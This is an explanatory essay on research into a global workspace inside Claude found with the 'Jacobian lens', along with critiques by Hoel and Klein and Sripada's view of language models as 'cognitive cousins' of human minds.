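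A defender of global workspace theory could reply that people may have stopped paying attention to a picture before it disappeared. But that changes the theory's prediction after the result is known, so the revised prediction needs a new test. The theory is a detailed account of part of human thought, and it may be wrong. Researchers have still used it to decide what to look for in a machine, which makes it a useful example for the question of whether we must understand human thought first.

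### A workspace inside Claude?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models contain something like a global workspace (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the team began by looking for activity that makes the model ready to say a particular word, even if it never says it.

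To find it, they calculated how a tiny change in the list of numbers at one position in a text would alter the final lists at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers for each layer:

J = average of (change in the final list ÷ change in this layer's list).

Leaving out a rescaling step, W × J × h gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, where h is the layer's list and W is the table that the model uses to turn its final list into word scores. Averaging matters because an activity pattern might lead to the word "spider" in one peculiar text without being connected to spiders in general. The researchers named the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table like J, and the activity it picks out the J-space.

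For example, the researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that needed an unspoken step, and the answer changed as intended in 70 per cent of them. When they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

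They also tested whether this activity matters more than the rest. They used a separate method to find the model's whole representation of an unspoken step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the part outside changed it in 28 per cent. When they swapped the outside part but kept the J-space fixed, the figure fell to 6 per cent. The larger part therefore affected the answers mostly by changing the J-space.

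According to workspace theory, people need the workspace for flexible thinking but not for routine processing. One experiment tested whether the same is true of the model. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal activity for "Spanish" with that for "French". When they asked it to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. In a broader test, suppressing the strongest J-space activity made the model much worse at answering questions with an unspoken step but hardly affected its ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative.

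The results were weaker when the researchers tested whether one piece of information was available for many purposes, as it should be in a workspace. They replaced "France" with "China" and asked the model for the capital, the main language and the continent, then made similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. They suggest that the lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary. That is plausible, but it means a failed swap is weak evidence against the theory.

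### Tests borrowed from human psychology

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic explains that it invited several experts to comment. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, had developed global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but they noticed that the first draft contained no evidence of ignition and recommended looking for it.

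Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model artificial mixtures of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly as they changed the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other, and switched abruptly between them as the mixture changed. This resembles ignition, but the switch also appeared when they measured all the activity in those layers, so it isn't specific to the J-space. Other researchers had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The resemblance to ignition is weak evidence for a workspace, because a network without one might well behave the same way.

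Dehaene and Naccache proposed another test, drawn from research on self-control, in which the model has to work against its automatic response. The researchers showed it a passage that implied France without naming it, and told it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the activity for "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France, but when told to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. This result is more informative because the theory gave a reason to expect damage in one task and not the other.

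The researchers behind the theory also point out differences. In the brain, signals travel in loops that can keep a thought going, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once and can loop only by writing a word and then reading it. The transformer still has access to all the earlier text. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, which usually has room for three or four items. About 25 words were active in it at once, though many of these were aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six stayed active.

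The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much less impressed. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. He adds that experiments on language models are very hard to control, that the paper will probably never go through peer review, and that a company can profit from making its product seem conscious. His concern about falsifiability is reasonable if anyone uses the J-space to measure consciousness. The method selects whatever a model is ready to report, so it can't detect a conscious state that the model couldn't report, or show that a reportable state isn't conscious.

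Gurnee and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the activity the model can report is also the activity it uses for flexible reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their claim could have turned out false, since the model might have kept answering 8 after they replaced its representation of a spider, or it might have started writing French. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

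Hoel's worry about controls is harder to answer, because most of the experiments come from the company that built the model. The outside commentary is not fully independent either, because Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in their own theory and disclose that Dehaene used Claude to help write the first draft. The best remedy would be for other teams to repeat the main experiments on open models.

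An unproven theory of human thought can therefore guide a good test on a machine. The theory gave the researchers a reason to expect that one change would affect some tasks but not others, and the results of the experiments with Spanish and spiders would still hold even if neuroscientists abandoned it. But its success in Claude only weakly supports it as an account of human thought. As the paper notes, any system that has to use an intermediate result for several purposes would benefit from storing it in a common form. A machine might have a workspace for that reason even if the brain has none.

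### Different formats or cognitive cousins?

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) argues that transformers handle language in a fundamentally different way from people. He bases this on format, meaning how a system structures information and what it can do with that structure. A set has no order, a list puts items in order, and a tree or a network can have more complicated relations between items. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A tree can show this directly by grouping "to the cabinet" under "keys".

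Like most cognitive scientists, Klein assumes that people need something richer than a list to process language. He argues that the numbers a transformer passes from layer to layer can support at most a list. In his view, a language model is a model of the texts people have written, not of the abilities they used to write them. He does not mean this as an insult. He thinks language is partly a technology for producing new language from old, and that people and machines have learned to use it by different means. He discusses only very simple language models, and he admits in a note on the draft that he is not entirely happy with it, though he stands by the general argument.

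However, programmers routinely build complicated formats out of simple ones, as Klein acknowledges, and a transformer might do the same. Adam Karvonen found that a language model trained only on written chess moves contained a representation of the board, which has more structure than a list. Klein could reply that a model can contain information about a structure without using a format that has that structure. To answer him, researchers would have to show that the model works with the structure. Karvonen took a step towards this by editing the model's internal board. The Jacobian lens can't settle the matter, because it produces only a ranked list of words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model relates them.

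Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, takes nearly the opposite view. In an August 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, he called language models our "cognitive cousins". He thinks much of what the brain does is prediction, and that training a machine to predict leads it to many of the same solutions.

Sripada's evidence includes odd effects that psychologists discovered decades ago. People who hear a list of words remember the first and last ones best, and recalling one word tends to bring the next one to mind. They stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". They find a green L among red Ls at once, but search slowly for it among red Ls and green Ts. Sripada reports each of these effects in language models or in models that also process images. He infers that the mechanisms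 are probably similar too, since psychologists know something about what causes the effects in people.

These matches are better evidence than fluent conversation, but a different mechanism could produce some of them. A transformer might favour the last words of a list because recent words usually help most in predicting the next one, whereas people may still be holding those words in short-term memory.

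Sripada agrees that counting similarities and differences in behaviour won't settle the question. His interviewer, the physicist Sean Carroll, said he had taken chatbots' failure to count the r's in "strawberry" as very good evidence that they don't think as people do. Sripada replied that models receive words as tokens and rarely deal with single letters, so the mistake may have more to do with their input than with how they think. The same problem arises when comparing a person who has to remember twenty digits with a model that still has them in its prompt.

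Sripada and his Michigan colleague Richard Lewis have therefore begun to look inside the models. According to Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Lewis found that a transformer's attention patterns predict how long people look at particular words, although nobody trained it to do so. Sripada studies tasks in which an automatic response conflicts with the right one, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. He has found a similar division in language models between automatic processing and a slower kind that draws on context. This fits the results on Spanish and French.

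Sripada plans to scan people's brains during these tasks and compare the results with activity in the models. Given the experiment on attention heads, a match alone won't be enough. He would also need to switch off the parts of the model whose activity resembles the brain's when people resist saying "red", and check whether the model then says "red" but can still read the word.
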